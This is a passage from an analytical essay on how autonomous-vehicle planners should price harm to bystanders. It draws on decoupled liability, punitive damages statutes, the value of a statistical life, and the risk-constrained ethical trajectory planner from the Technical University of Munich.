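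*Found Money?* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2000) finds in a bargaining model that such statutes reduce both settlement amounts and the likelihood of trial, because both sides try to keep the state from taking a share. A law meant to reduce the plaintiff's windfall therefore also reduces what the defendant pays.

A dispute in Oregon shows how this can happen even after a verdict. Horvitz & Levy's *Oregon Supreme Court decides certified question from Ninth Circuit* (2010) reports that a jury awarded James Patton $900,000 in punitive damages against the retailer Target. Oregon's statute entitled the state to 60 percent of punitive damages, so Patton would have kept $360,000, and any settlement of the punitive claim between $360,000 and $900,000 left both him and Target better off. They settled before the judge entered judgment, without notice to the state or its approval, according to FindLaw's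 *Patton v. Target Corporation*. The state intervened, but Oregon's Supreme Court ruled against it. The case notes in Oregon Public Law's *Distribution of punitive damages* say that the state can enforce its share only after the court has entered judgment.

Other states have tried to prevent this. In Indiana, where the state takes 75 percent of punitive damages, a defendant who loses a punitive verdict must notify the attorney general, under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Payment and allocation of damages; notification; negotiation of award* (2026). That makes it harder to settle quietly after the verdict, but the parties can still settle before it. *Uncle Sam and the Partitioning Punitive Problem*, a law review article, instead proposes an expanded federal tax on punitive damages, because parties can so easily avoid the state statutes by settling.

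States do sometimes collect their share of punitive awards. Mesh Medical Device News Desk (2017) reports that Georgia was due 75 percent, or about $1.3 million, of a $1.75 million punitive award to a woman who had sued the maker of her pelvic implant. But a state may have its own reasons to give up the money. Horvitz & Levy's *Oregon Drops Punitive Damages Claim in Order to Save Jobs* (2009) describes how Oregon settled its claim to about $200 million of a punitive verdict against the truck manufacturer Freightliner. In California, a 2004 law gave the state 75 percent of punitive awards but expired after two years. The governor had estimated that it might raise as much as $450 million, which Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2004), a law firm that represents businesses, thought unlikely.

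The statutes provide little evidence of how a general system would affect accidents, because punitive damages are rare and none of these accounts measures whether defendants became more careful. They provide better evidence about settlements, where parties bargained around the state's share when they could. Parties would have more to gain from this if a legislature tripled the payment on street A.

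### Accidents that either side could prevent

Cutting the award creates a further problem when the victim could also have prevented the accident. *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) gives an example in which an injurer can prevent a fatal accident at a cost of 20 and the victim can do so at a cost of 40. If the accident happens, the injurer owes the victim's family 100. The injurer should take the precaution because it can do so at a lower cost. But the award cannot compensate the victim for her own death, so she has a strong reason to protect herself. An injurer who expects her to do so can save 20 by doing nothing.

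Two outcomes are stable. Either the injurer takes care and the victim relies on it, or the victim takes care at twice the cost and the injurer relies on her. If each relies on the other, the victim dies. D'Antoni and Tabbach see this last situation in an 1882 Iowa case. A railway brakeman signalled for the train to slow down and then went between the moving cars to uncouple them, but the crew ignored his signal.

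When money can compensate for the injury, an award slightly above 60 solves the problem. The victim's remaining loss is then below 40, so she has no reason to pay for the precaution, and the injurer knows it has to act. If the law cuts her award to save on litigation, the bad outcome becomes possible again. D'Antoni and Tabbach therefore argue that Polinsky and Che's conclusion needs to be qualified for accidents of this kind.

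Their analysis also gives an argument for higher payments in fatal cases. When the payment is 100, an injurer takes the precaution if it expects more than one victim in five to be careless. Raising the payment to 400 lowers that threshold to one in twenty. Over time, more injurers take care and victims learn to rely on them, which gives the remaining injurers a stronger reason to take care. The larger payment helps even though the person who died cannot receive any of it.

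Pedestrian crossings are their everyday example. Drivers in parts of the United States and Canada usually stop for pedestrians, while in Italy and Israel pedestrians have to make sure the road is clear, although the liability rules are much the same. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, but a planner could still produce the same pattern on street A. If its vehicles drive fast, residents become wary, and if the planner counts their wariness as a lower probability of collision, it has even less reason to slow down. Residents then stay safe by waiting longer at the kerb, and no court will count that lost time.

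### Paying the state when self-driving cars collide

Shavell (2019) goes further in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* and would give the whole payment to the state. In his starting example, two fully autonomous vehicles collide and each owner loses $25,000. The accident costs society $50,000, but with no liability each owner bears only their own $25,000.

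Under strict liability, A's total cost, including A's own loss, is still $25,000, because A pays B $25,000 and receives the same amount from B. Making the manufacturers liable has the same result. Each manufacturer expects to pay for the harm its cars do to others and recovers the money from its customers, most efficiently through a fee for each mile they travel. A's fee reflects $25,000 for each accident, and B's manufacturer compensates A for A's own loss.

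Shavell argues that making manufacturers liable leaves the level of risk unchanged, because it replaces one incentive to build safe cars with another of equal size. Without liability, buyers bear their own losses, so they will pay for a car that protects them. With liability, buyers no longer worry about their own losses, and the manufacturer worries about losses to the other car instead.

In one of Shavell's examples, a safety feature costs $1,000 and reduces the expected number of accidents by 0.025. At $50,000 per accident, it saves society $1,250, so the car should have it. But the buyer saves only $625, with or without strict liability, so he does not buy it. Drivers also travel too much. Driving another 1,000 miles causes an expected $750 of harm but costs the owner only $375, so he makes the extra trips even if they are worth only $400 to him.

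If the damages go to the state, A bears his own $25,000 loss and pays for B's, either directly or through the mileage fee. He counts the full $50,000, so he buys the safety feature and skips the extra trips. B does the same. Together they bear $100,000 for an accident that costs $50,000, but this does not make them too cautious, because they are strangers and each decides alone. Fault rules could also lead manufacturers to install the feature, but once a car met the standard, its owner would again ignore the other driver's losses when deciding how far to travel.

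Accident victims would have to rely on their own insurance, which Shavell considers a cheaper way to compensate people than the courts. He also points out that A and B could save $50,000 between them by hiding the accident. He therefore recommends the rule mainly for autonomous vehicles, whose electronic records would make an accident hard to hide, and is unsure whether it would work elsewhere.

Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Verhicles?*, an abstract for the 2021 conference of the German Law and Economics Association, traces the idea to a "double liability rule" that Finsinger and Pauly proposed in 1990. He thinks lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it and would sooner abolish liability for accidents and impose public fines. He also notes that if Shavell is right, legal systems have been mistaken for more than two thousand years in making injurers compensate victims. That is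 a reason to check the argument carefully, but Wagner only asks whether it is sound and does not identify an error in it. *Liability for Robots* proposes a different way to encourage investment in safety, which is to make manufacturers liable for the accidents that still happen when nobody was negligent.

Shavell's result depends on both parties causing and suffering the harm. A pedestrian on street A is not the operator's customer, so compensating her does not weaken the operator's incentive. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability, with a defence for the victim's carelessness, may already work tolerably well when one side causes the harm and the other suffers nearly all of it. Sending the $2 million to the state would therefore not make the vehicles more careful on street A, and the family would lose its compensation unless it had bought insurance. If the state measured the harm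 by lost earnings, the operator would still pay three times as much for a death on street B.

Making the vehicles slow on both streets requires a payment measured differently from the award, whoever receives the money.

### The same number with no payment behind it

The useful part of legal decoupling is the higher figure, and a developer can adopt it without waiting for a legislature. Under internal decoupling, the developer sets the planner's harm price for a death on street A at $6 million, while the operator still owes $2 million and the family receives it. The vehicles slow down as much as they would if the operator owed $6 million.

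Most of the difficulties described in the literature then disappear, because they come from moving money. Families have the same reason to sue as before, so claims will fall only if the vehicles hurt fewer people. The operator has no extra payment to fight in court and no state share to avoid by settling. Nobody can profit by inventing an accident, or by hiding one to escape a surcharge.

The developer also needs to know less than an agency would. Polinsky and Che list what an agency would have to estimate to set the best payment and award, including how the award affects lawsuits and how lawsuits affect care. A harm price enters the planner's score directly, so it is not reduced by the chance that a victim will sue, that the suit will succeed, or that the bill will be shared. In the earlier example, the payment had to exceed $15 million on street B and $20 million on street A to make the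 vehicles slow down. A harm price just above $4.5 million slows them on both streets.

The operator's wealth also doesn't limit the price its planner can put on a death. If a small company can pay at most $1 million, no court can make a death cost it more, so liability isn't enough to make slowing down worthwhile on either street. Its planner can still price a death at $6 million. The planner can also slow down where a court would have excused driving fast.

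Internal decoupling does not solve the problem of mutual reliance that D'Antoni and Tabbach describe. A planner that predicts pedestrians will keep out of its way will assign a low probability to harm, whatever price it puts on a death. A higher price still helps, as a higher payment would, because the planner then takes the precaution even when it predicts that only a few people will be careless.

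The developer gives up the legal force behind the number. The table compares the two approaches on street A, again assuming that the operator is certain to pay in full and that nobody settles to avoid the state's share.

| | Legal decoupling | Internal decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Family receives | $2 million | $2 million |
| State receives | $4 million | Nothing |
| Operator pays | $6 million | $2 million |
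| Planner's harm price | $6 million | $6 million |
| Who sets the higher figure | Legislature or court | Developer |
| Daily value to the operator of slowing down | $600 | $200 |
| Daily cost of slowing down | $450 | $450 |
| Operator's expected daily result | Gains $150 | Loses $250 |

Legal decoupling changes the operator's exposure, so a planner built to minimize liability slows down without any change to its design. Casey's profit-maximizing firm would comply with legal decoupling. Internal decoupling leaves the exposure at $2 million and requires the firm to ignore it. For an operator with a hundred streets like street A, the same caution would save about $5.5 million a year under legal decoupling but cost about $9.1 million a year under internal decoupling. The operator could stop paying that cost at any time by changing the planner's price on harm back.

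## Give the planner a uniform or minimum price for harm

A developer that separates its planner's harm price from what the operator owes still has to choose that price. In the last example, the developer used the $6 million award from street B, though there was little reason to choose it except that it was the higher of two awards. A more principled choice is a uniform price, which is the same for every victim with a given severity of injury. Another is a floor price, where the planner uses a set minimum or the legal exposure, whichever is higher. Under both rules, courts still award individualized damages and the operator still pays them.

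If *s* stands for the severity of an injury, the rules are

uniform price: hᵢ(*s*) = U(*s*)

floor price: hᵢ(*s*) = the larger of F(*s*) and Eᵢ(*s*)

Eᵢ(*s*) is the operator's legal exposure for injuring person *i* with severity *s*. U(*s*) and F(*s*) do not depend on who is injured. The rest of the planner's score stays the same.

No author seems to have proposed exactly this for AI systems, so the proposal has to be assembled from related work. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, comes closest. He suggests that an automated vehicle could value a death at the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and that its designers could give every human life an equal value, but he does not connect the figure to damages. The economist Kip Viscusi does, and wants companies to stop using damages to value lives when they design products, though he was writing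 about car parts. The theory of decoupled liability adds that the amount used to deter harm can differ from the amount used to compensate victims.

### Five prices on two streets

If slowing down costs $450 a day, it is worthwhile on either street at any harm price above $4.5 million. If it cost $550 a day, the threshold would be $5.5 million. The table again assumes that the operator pays every award in full.

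| Harm price for a death | Street A | Street B | Where the vehicles slow, at $450 a day | Where they slow, at $550 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | $2 million | $6 million | B only | B only |
| Uniform, at the mean award | $4 million | $4 million | Neither | Neither |
| Uniform, $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | Both | Neither |
| Floor, $5 million | $5 million | $6 million | Both | B only |
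| Uniform, $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | Both | Both |

The mean award is the worst choice in the table, although it seems the natural uniform price because it leaves the planner's average valuation of a death unchanged. The people on street B lose their protection without any gain to the people on street A, and the number of additional deaths doubles. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off while helping nobody.

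A minimum price can raise the planner's price for harm above legal exposure but never lower it, so nobody gets less care than before as long as the planner decides about each street separately. Some inequality remains, however. At $550 a day, the $5 million minimum is too low to make the planner protect street A, while the higher legal exposure on street B still makes it protect that street. A uniform price of $5 million would remove this inequality, but the planner would then protect neither street.

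The difference between the two rules shrinks once exposure falls below the award. With the earlier discounts, the operator expects to pay only $600,000 for a death on street A and $1.8 million on street B. Both sums are below the $5 million floor, so the planner uses $5 million on both streets, and at $550 a day it slows on neither. An award would have to exceed about $16.7 million before exposure rose above the floor. In practice, any reasonable floor will mostly behave like a uniform price, so a developer should worry more about the level than about which rule to choose.

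### The value of a statistical life

American agencies have needed such a number for decades to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. They use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a population is willing to pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Economists estimate it mainly by comparing wages in more and less dangerous jobs. They adjust for other differences between the workers and the jobs to find how much extra pay goes with the extra danger. In an example from *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015), workers accept an extra $910 a year for a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed. Among 10,000 such workers, one death is expected and the extra pay totals $9.1 million, so the VSL is $9.1 million.

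This is far more than the same workers would have earned. Viscusi cites a large set of American studies in which the average VSL was $14 million and average earnings were $43,767 a year. Without discounting, that VSL is about ten times what a person would earn in 32 years at that salary. A planner that bases its price for harm on lost earnings therefore puts a low price on everybody, including the people on street B.

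The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million in 2025 dollars as the current value, effective since March 2026. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department updates the value by multiplying a base value by the growth in prices and in real incomes. At $14.2 million, slowing down is worth $1,420 a day on both streets.

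Such estimates are uncertain, so the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, tells its analysts to test their results at $7.9 million and $18.5 million as well as at the central value of $13.2 million (in 2023 dollars). A developer can do the same. At a cost of $450 a day, the vehicles slow on both streets at any value in that range, so the uncertainty does not affect the decision. If slowing cost $1,000 a day, the threshold would be $10 million, and the decision would depend on which estimate the developer believed.

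Most crashes injure people without killing them, so the planner also needs U(*s*) for lesser injuries. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) sets a policy for valuing these injuries on a scale comparable with deaths. An older schedule of this kind, *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, grades injuries on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which rates a person's worst injury, and expresses the cost of each grade as a fraction of the cost of a death. The last column applies those fractions to a harm price of $10 million.

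| Grade of injury | Fraction of a death (2009 schedule) | Harm price |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.0028 | $28,000 |
| 2, moderate | 0.0437 | $437,000 |
| 3, serious | 0.0808 | $808,000 |
| 4, severe | 0.2008 | $2,008,000 |
| 5, critical | 0.6682 | $6,682,000 |
| Death | 1 | $10,000,000 |

The 2009 fractions are out of date, and a developer should take the current ones from the department's guidance. Police grade injuries on a coarser scale than the medical one, so crash records must be converted before the fractions can be applied. *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026), from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates truck safety, estimates the number of injuries of each medical grade by multiplying the number of crashes in each police category by conversion factors.

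The VSL suits a planner because it prices very small risks, and ordinary driving consists of such risks. Goodall warns against using it where a death is nearly certain. Paying $9.4 million, the department's figure when he was writing, does not make it legal to kill someone, and rescuers do not consult the VSL before digging for trapped miners. He suggests letting the price of a life rise steeply as the probability of death rises. That fits how people think about rescue, but across a fleet it would put too low a price on many small risks. A million manoeuvres that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of a death cause as many expected deaths as one manoeuvre that is certain to kill, yet their total price would be much lower. Using a constant price for everyday risks and reserving a steeper one for emergencies would reduce this discrepancy. The steeper price makes no difference on the two streets,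 where each pass of a vehicle adds only a minute risk.

### Why agencies use one figure for rich and poor

The department's formula raises the figure as the country gets richer, but applies the same figure to rich and poor neighbourhoods. If willingness to pay for safety justifies the figure, and richer people are willing to pay more, consistency seems to require a higher figure for them.

Cass Sunstein, who with Posner compared agency figures with wrongful-death damages, argued in *Valuing Life: A Plea for Disaggregation* that the figure should vary by type of risk, with a higher value for preventing cancer, for example. He would also vary it by the people at risk, even where that gave some groups a lower number. His argument is about the interests of poor people. If a rule makes everyone buy a $90 safety improvement, a poor buyer who would pay only $50 for it loses $40 worth of other things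 in the name of equality.

Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, also gives the case for a single figure. Supporters hold that it respects people as equals, takes harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich, avoids the insult of an official lower price, and builds some redistribution into regulation. Legal Planet's *Should We Use Regulation to Reduce Inequality* (2023) argues that society owes equal resources to protecting each member's life, so what each person would pay is irrelevant. Center for Progressive Reform's *The Backdoor Discrimination of Cost-Benefit Analysis* objects that if regulators valued the lives of the rich more highly, they would limit toxins in caviar more strictly than the same toxins in cheaper food.

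Much of this dispute depends on who pays for the precaution. Suppose the residents of street A would together pay $300 a day for the reduction in risk, which implies a VSL of $3 million. If the operator recovers the $450 cost of slowing down through higher delivery charges on street A alone, the residents pay $450 for something worth $300 to them, and Sunstein's objection holds. If the operator's owners or its customers across the whole city pay, the residents get $300 of safety for little or nothing. An economist could reply that the residents would rather have $450 in cash, and no doubt they would, but an operator that drives at full speed does not give them the cash.

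Sunstein's argument is therefore strong for products people buy for themselves and weak for risks that a company imposes on bystanders. A delivery vehicle on street A mostly puts bystanders at risk. If the planner followed his advice and used a VSL of $3 million on street A and perhaps $12 million on street B, it would slow only on street B, as it did when it copied the awards.

Attempts to vary the figure by income or age have been criticized or withdrawn. *Taking All Men Are Created Equal Seriously* notes that in 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, reported on estimates that valued an expected death at $1.5 million in wealthy countries, $300,000 in middle-income ones and $100,000 in poor ones. Critics called this fundamentally unfair. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice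 the adult figure. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing legal and fairness problems, and returned to a single figure for all ages.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a larger change a month earlier. Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by cutting fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. It still counts what the rules cost industry. The agency said its earlier estimates gave a false sense of precision, though a former EPA official replied that it could publish a range instead. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026) cites an earlier agency estimate that one rule on fine particles would bring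 up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

An EPA spokesperson insisted that the agency still considers health even when it does not put a dollar value on it. The law professor Richard Revesz, interviewed in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), thinks an effect without a dollar figure is easier to ignore when the costs beside it have one. The agency's defence may be true of officials, who can read a paragraph about asthma and let it influence a decision. But a planner that adds up costs gives no weight to a harm without a price, unless the designer has written a separate rule against causing it.

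The EPA's change does not affect the transportation figure, but it shows that tying U(*s*) to whatever an agency currently publishes makes the price depend on that agency's politics. It would be safer for the developer to fix the figure in advance, with a stated formula for inflation.

### Viscusi's advice to car companies

Viscusi wants companies to use the VSL when they decide how safe to make a product. He cites a series of decisions in which American carmakers valued lives at roughly what they would owe in court, as a planner that minimizes liability would.

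In 1973 a General Motors engineer, Edward Ivey, estimated the value of preventing fatal fuel fires. He priced each death at $200,000, which made prevention worth $2.20 per new car. Lawyers for burn victims later argued that moving the fuel tank would have removed the danger for $8.59 a car. At Ivey's price the change was not worth making. Viscusi repeats the calculation with a value of a statistical life of $7 million and gets a benefit of $77 a car.

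His comparison makes the VSL look a little better than it should, because the $7 million is in 2000 dollars and consumer prices nearly quadrupled between 1973, when Ivey wrote, and 2000. In 1973 dollars the benefit is closer to $20 a car, which is still more than twice the cost of moving the tank, so the conclusion still holds.

The same correction would have changed Ford's decision about the Pinto. Ford also priced a death at $200,000, and it expected 180 deaths. With its other figures unchanged, a price of about $690,000 per death would have justified the $11 part. In the GM ignition-switch case, the company estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million and did not begin one until 2014. GM acknowledged thirteen deaths, which come to $118 million at the department's $9.1 million per death. Viscusi admits that this comparison uses hindsight, because GM published no estimate of the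 risk it saw in 2007.

Viscusi says the carmakers confused two purposes. Damages work like insurance, replacing part of what a family has lost after a death. The VSL is a price for reducing the chance of a death beforehand. A company choosing a design is deciding how much to spend on reducing that chance, so it should use the VSL.

Viscusi would pair this with legal protection, because juries have punished carmakers for weighing lives against costs, and mock jurors in his experiments did so even when the company used the government's figure. A company would qualify by following the procedures that federal agencies use for major rules and by adopting the Department of Transportation's VSL. If the analysis showed that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could cite the analysis in its defence, but a plaintiff could not introduce it separately. The company would lose the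 protection if it left out a feature that the analysis showed was worth its cost. Viscusi also sketches a stronger version, in which companies submit their analyses to the department for approval and can then use compliance as a defence to a negligence claim.

This scheme would be somewhat harder to apply to a planner, because a planner makes a small risk analysis every time it picks an action, whereas Ford analysed one fuel tank. No department could approve each analysis, so the protection would have to apply to the harm price and the method for estimating probabilities. An operator whose planner used a harm price of $14.2 million and drove at full speed only where slowing cost more than $1,420 a day could then show a court why it did so, but an operator whose planner used $2 million on street A could not.

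The case for the VSL also needs some adjustment when the victim is a stranger. Viscusi judges a design by whether informed customers would choose it, since they both pay for the safety and benefit from it, but the pedestrians on street A have no say in the choice. He acknowledges that the standard figure may be too low for risks people did not accept, because it is based on workers who chose their jobs, and those who mind danger most will have avoided the dangerous ones. Some estimates for particular groups of workers reach $20 million or more.

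People also react more strongly to losing safety than to gaining it. In one survey Viscusi describes, shoppers would pay an extra $1.04 a bottle for an insecticide that lowered the risk of poisoning by 5 in 10,000. When researchers offered a product that raised the risk by only 1 in 10,000, 77 percent refused to buy it at any discount, and the rest wanted $2.86 off. Viscusi is unsure whether this reaction reflects a real loss or an overreaction, and he keeps the ordinary VSL as his measure until someone shows the loss is real. But he concludes that the VSL may be a minimum for penalties for defects. The same reasoning supports using it as a minimum price for harm to bystanders.

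### Replace the exposure, do not add to it

Adding the uniform price on top of legal exposure in the planner's objective would undo much of the reform. A cautious developer might do this because the operator really will have to pay damages. With a uniform $10 million added to exposure, the planner's price for a death would be $12 million on street A and $16 million on street B, so the $4 million gap would remain. If slowing cost $1,400 a day, the vehicles would slow on street B, where it would be worth $1,600, but not on street A, where it would be worth $1,200.

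Adding the award to the VSL also counts part of the harm twice. A worker who demands $910 to accept a risk of death is presumably thinking partly of the wages he would never earn, so the VSL already includes at least part of his lost earnings, and the award includes them again. A developer may reasonably believe that the VSL leaves something out, such as the cost of emergency care or the loss to the family. If so, the remedy is to raise U(*s*) by the same amount for everyone.

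Viscusi applies this principle to courts. When a company's conduct justifies punitive damages and the company was certain to be caught, he wants compensatory and punitive damages to add up to the VSL. With a VSL of $9.1 million, punitive damages would be $7.1 million for a death on street A and $3.1 million for one on street B, so the operator would pay the same total for each. Under the hypothetical reform that added $8 million to every award, the totals still differed, at $10 million and $14 million.

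A floor price avoids the problem because the planner takes the larger of two numbers, not their sum. Under either rule, though, exposure can still enter through the ordinary cost C(*a*). Suppose an insurer charges the operator by the mile, with a surcharge for fast driving that reflects expected claims on each street. The surcharge would be $200 a day on street A and $600 on street B. If an engineer enters it as an operating cost, like fuel, the planner counts the uniform price plus legal exposure, although nobody decided that it should. The developer has to take every cost that depends on compensating victims out of C(*a*) and leave it in the company's accounts, but can keep vehicle repairs in C(*a*).

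### Writing the price into a planner

An engineer can directly edit the price of harm in a hand-written cost function. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Lombrozo and Teller, 2015), a patent granted to Google, describes a car stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. The car weighs the benefit of changing lanes for a better view against the risks. An example table, which Goodall reproduces, lists a magnitude and a probability for each bad event, and the penalty is their product. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, for a penalty of 1. Losing the view from a camera has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 percent, which also gives a penalty of 1.

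The magnitudes were only illustrations. If 100,000 units stood for $10 million, losing the camera view would cost $1,000, which is absurd. Multiplying every magnitude by a hundred would change none of the car's choices, because they depend on the ratio between harm and everything else. A developer adopting a uniform price therefore has to express time, comfort and energy in the same unit as harm.

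Goodall also values time, using the Department of Transportation's 2015 figure of $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel. If a death is valued at $9.4 million, a planner should delay a passenger by an hour to remove a risk of death of about 1 in 700,000, and by one second to remove a risk of about 1 in 2.5 billion.

Many research planners already have half of what this proposal requires, a uniform scale for harm. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) multiplies the probability of each collision by its estimated harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and deliberately leaves open whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) puts two kinds of collision on a common cost scale that rises steeply with the severity of injury. Both scales are uniform because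 neither includes income. But a scale from 0 to 1 only ranks harms against one another, so the level of the price still depends on how heavily the designer weighs harm against progress along the road.

A learned planner is harder to adjust. In reinforcement learning, a system practises in simulation and gradually favours whatever earns the most reward. The designer can subtract $10 million from the reward whenever the simulated car kills someone, but if a manoeuvre kills once in 10 million tries, the system will almost never encounter that penalty while learning. Engineers also commonly cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, and a cap equivalent to $10,000 would reduce the $10 million penalty to $10,000. A better method is for the simulator to estimate the risk of each manoeuvre and subtract the expected harm from the reward every time. At a 1-in-10-million risk, the deduction is $1.

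Some developers instead learn the reward from people who compare recordings of drives and pick the one they prefer. These people cannot see a 1-in-10-million risk in a recording, so their choices will not reflect a sensible price for it. Their choices will reflect some taste for caution, and adding an explicit harm price would count that caution twice. They may also reflect attitudes to particular neighbourhoods, and a language model used as the judge may introduce unequal valuations of its own. Developers can get around this by showing the judges only pairs of drives with the same expected harm, so that the system learns about comfort and courtesy from their choices, and subtracting the harm price from the learned reward separately.

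Goodall prefers explicit risk sums to machine learning because investigators can trace the calculation after a crash and correct a setting. With a learned planner, they can still measure the price from outside. They run the car on two simulated streets that differ only in who lives there, and on each they raise the cost of slowing down until the car no longer slows. That cost, divided by how much slowing down reduces the risk of a death, is the price the planner is using. If it is lower on one street than on the other, the price is not uniform, whatever number the developer entered.

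Even a price that passes this test can leave people unequally safe, because the planner multiplies it by the probability and severity of harm, which differ from person to person. Goodall noticed that a car choosing which of two motorcyclists to hit would pick the one wearing a helmet, because he is more likely to survive. He also describes a Google patent in which a car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves towards the small car, because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. An automated car may also leave a longer gap behind heavy vehicles, which are more dangerous to hit, and so run into small, cheap cars more often. If the cheap cars mostly belong to people with low incomes, those people bear more of the risk even though the price is the same for everyone.

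## Replace the price with a constraint on how risk is spread

A uniform price treats every death alike, but the planner will still accept a death that costs too much to prevent. If it uses the Department of Transportation's price of $14.2 million per death, it will return the vehicles on street A to full speed when a busy season pushes the cost of slowing them to $1,500 a day. Anyone who thinks certain ways of treating people should be ruled out, however much time they would save a company, will want the planner to obey a constraint. A constraint is a condition that an action must meet before the planner compares its cost with anything else.

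Philosophers have long argued that the amount of harm is not all that matters. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, applies the argument to cars. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians, and a self-driving car could ram him, killing him but saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake instead and let the skid continue, because killing someone differs morally from allowing people to die.

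This does not yet justify a constraint. In Keeling's model, the car scores each outcome, and the score can reflect how the harm came about as well as its size. A designer could therefore penalize killing more than letting die, and a large enough benefit would still outweigh the penalty. Justifying a constraint requires the stronger claim that no benefit could justify the choice. That is plausible when a car chooses which of two people to hit by comparing their incomes, but much less so for tiny differences in risk, since nobody would close a motorway to even out a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

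Designers can constrain risk in several ways. If rᵢ(*a*) is the risk that action *a* imposes on person or street *i*, the main rules are

cap: rᵢ(*a*) ≤ R for every *i*

risk parity: the difference between r_A(*a*) and r_B(*a*) is at most *d*

ban on personal characteristics: the score stays the same if a person's income, age or sex changes and nothing physical does

Suppose the chance of a death on either street is 2 in 10,000 a day at full speed and 1 in 10,000 at the lower speed. A cap of 1.5 in 10,000 makes the vehicles use the lower speed on both streets. A risk-parity constraint with *d* below 1 in 10,000 makes them drive at the same speed on both, but allows either speed.

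The ban stops the operator from using residents' earnings to set the harm price, so the price has to be the same on both streets. It can still be too low to make the vehicles slow down on either. The ban also has to cover neighbourhood averages, because the planner could neglect street A using those alone.

### A planner built on five principles

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich combined several of these rules in a planner they described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023). They believed it was the first planner of its kind to follow the recommendations of a European Commission expert group on the ethics of automated vehicles.

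At each time step the planner generates many paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every nearby road user. Each person's risk is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment along the path.

The harm estimate depends on how abruptly a crash changes someone's speed. By the researchers' formula, a 75-kilogram pedestrian hit by a 1,500-kilogram car undergoes about 95 percent of the combined speed change, and the car about 5 percent. They fitted separate curves to American crash records for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. They left out age, gender and property damage.

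The planner then applies a cap, which the researchers call the maximum acceptable risk. In their example, a car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the cap and staying behind would not. If every available path exceeds the cap, the planner may still choose one, but based on risk alone, without considering speed or comfort. The cap cannot be zero, because a robot that accepts no risk never moves. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

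Among the paths that pass, the planner picks the lowest total of costs for risk, comfort and progress. The risk cost is

w_B × average risk + w_E × average gap in risk between pairs of people + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility discount

where each *w* is a weight that the developer chooses. The average gap represents equality. The greatest harm, which the planner counts however unlikely it is, represents the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off. Because harm lies between 0 and 1, the exponent γ, which is at least 1, makes this term smaller and offsets its neglect of probability.

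The responsibility discount gives less weight to people who create the danger, such as a pedestrian who breaks traffic rules. It also gives motorists slightly less weight because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The discount never reduces anyone's weight to zero, so the five teenagers in Casey's example would still count for something, whereas under contributory negligence they counted for nothing. The researchers accept that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one running for his life.

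Only the cap is a constraint in this design. Equality and priority for the worst-off are cost terms, and enough saved time can outweigh them. The planner also divides total risk by the number of people present, so that the risk cost doesn't depend on how many there are, but it doesn't divide the value of progress in the same way. The same risk to one pedestrian therefore weighs ten times as much with two road users nearby as with twenty, which in effect lowers the price of a death as the street gets busier.

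Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimized only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, their planner and the selfish one exposed the car to similar risk, but their planner exposed everyone else to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car, because a collision injures them more.

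The simulated crashes gave weaker support. The harm to other road users was similar under the fair planner and the selfish one, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of crashes. The other vehicles and people in the simulation did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility discount. TUM (2023) announced plans to try the software on a research vehicle named EDGAR, but at that point all the evidence came from simulation.

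The experiment also cannot show what the equality term contributes, because the researchers applied several principles at once. Much of the improvement may come simply from counting other people's risk, as it did in the 2026 simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues. The threshold penalty in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, from the same year, works much like a cap. Neither study tests whether risk is spread evenly between neighbourhoods.

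### The price inside a cap

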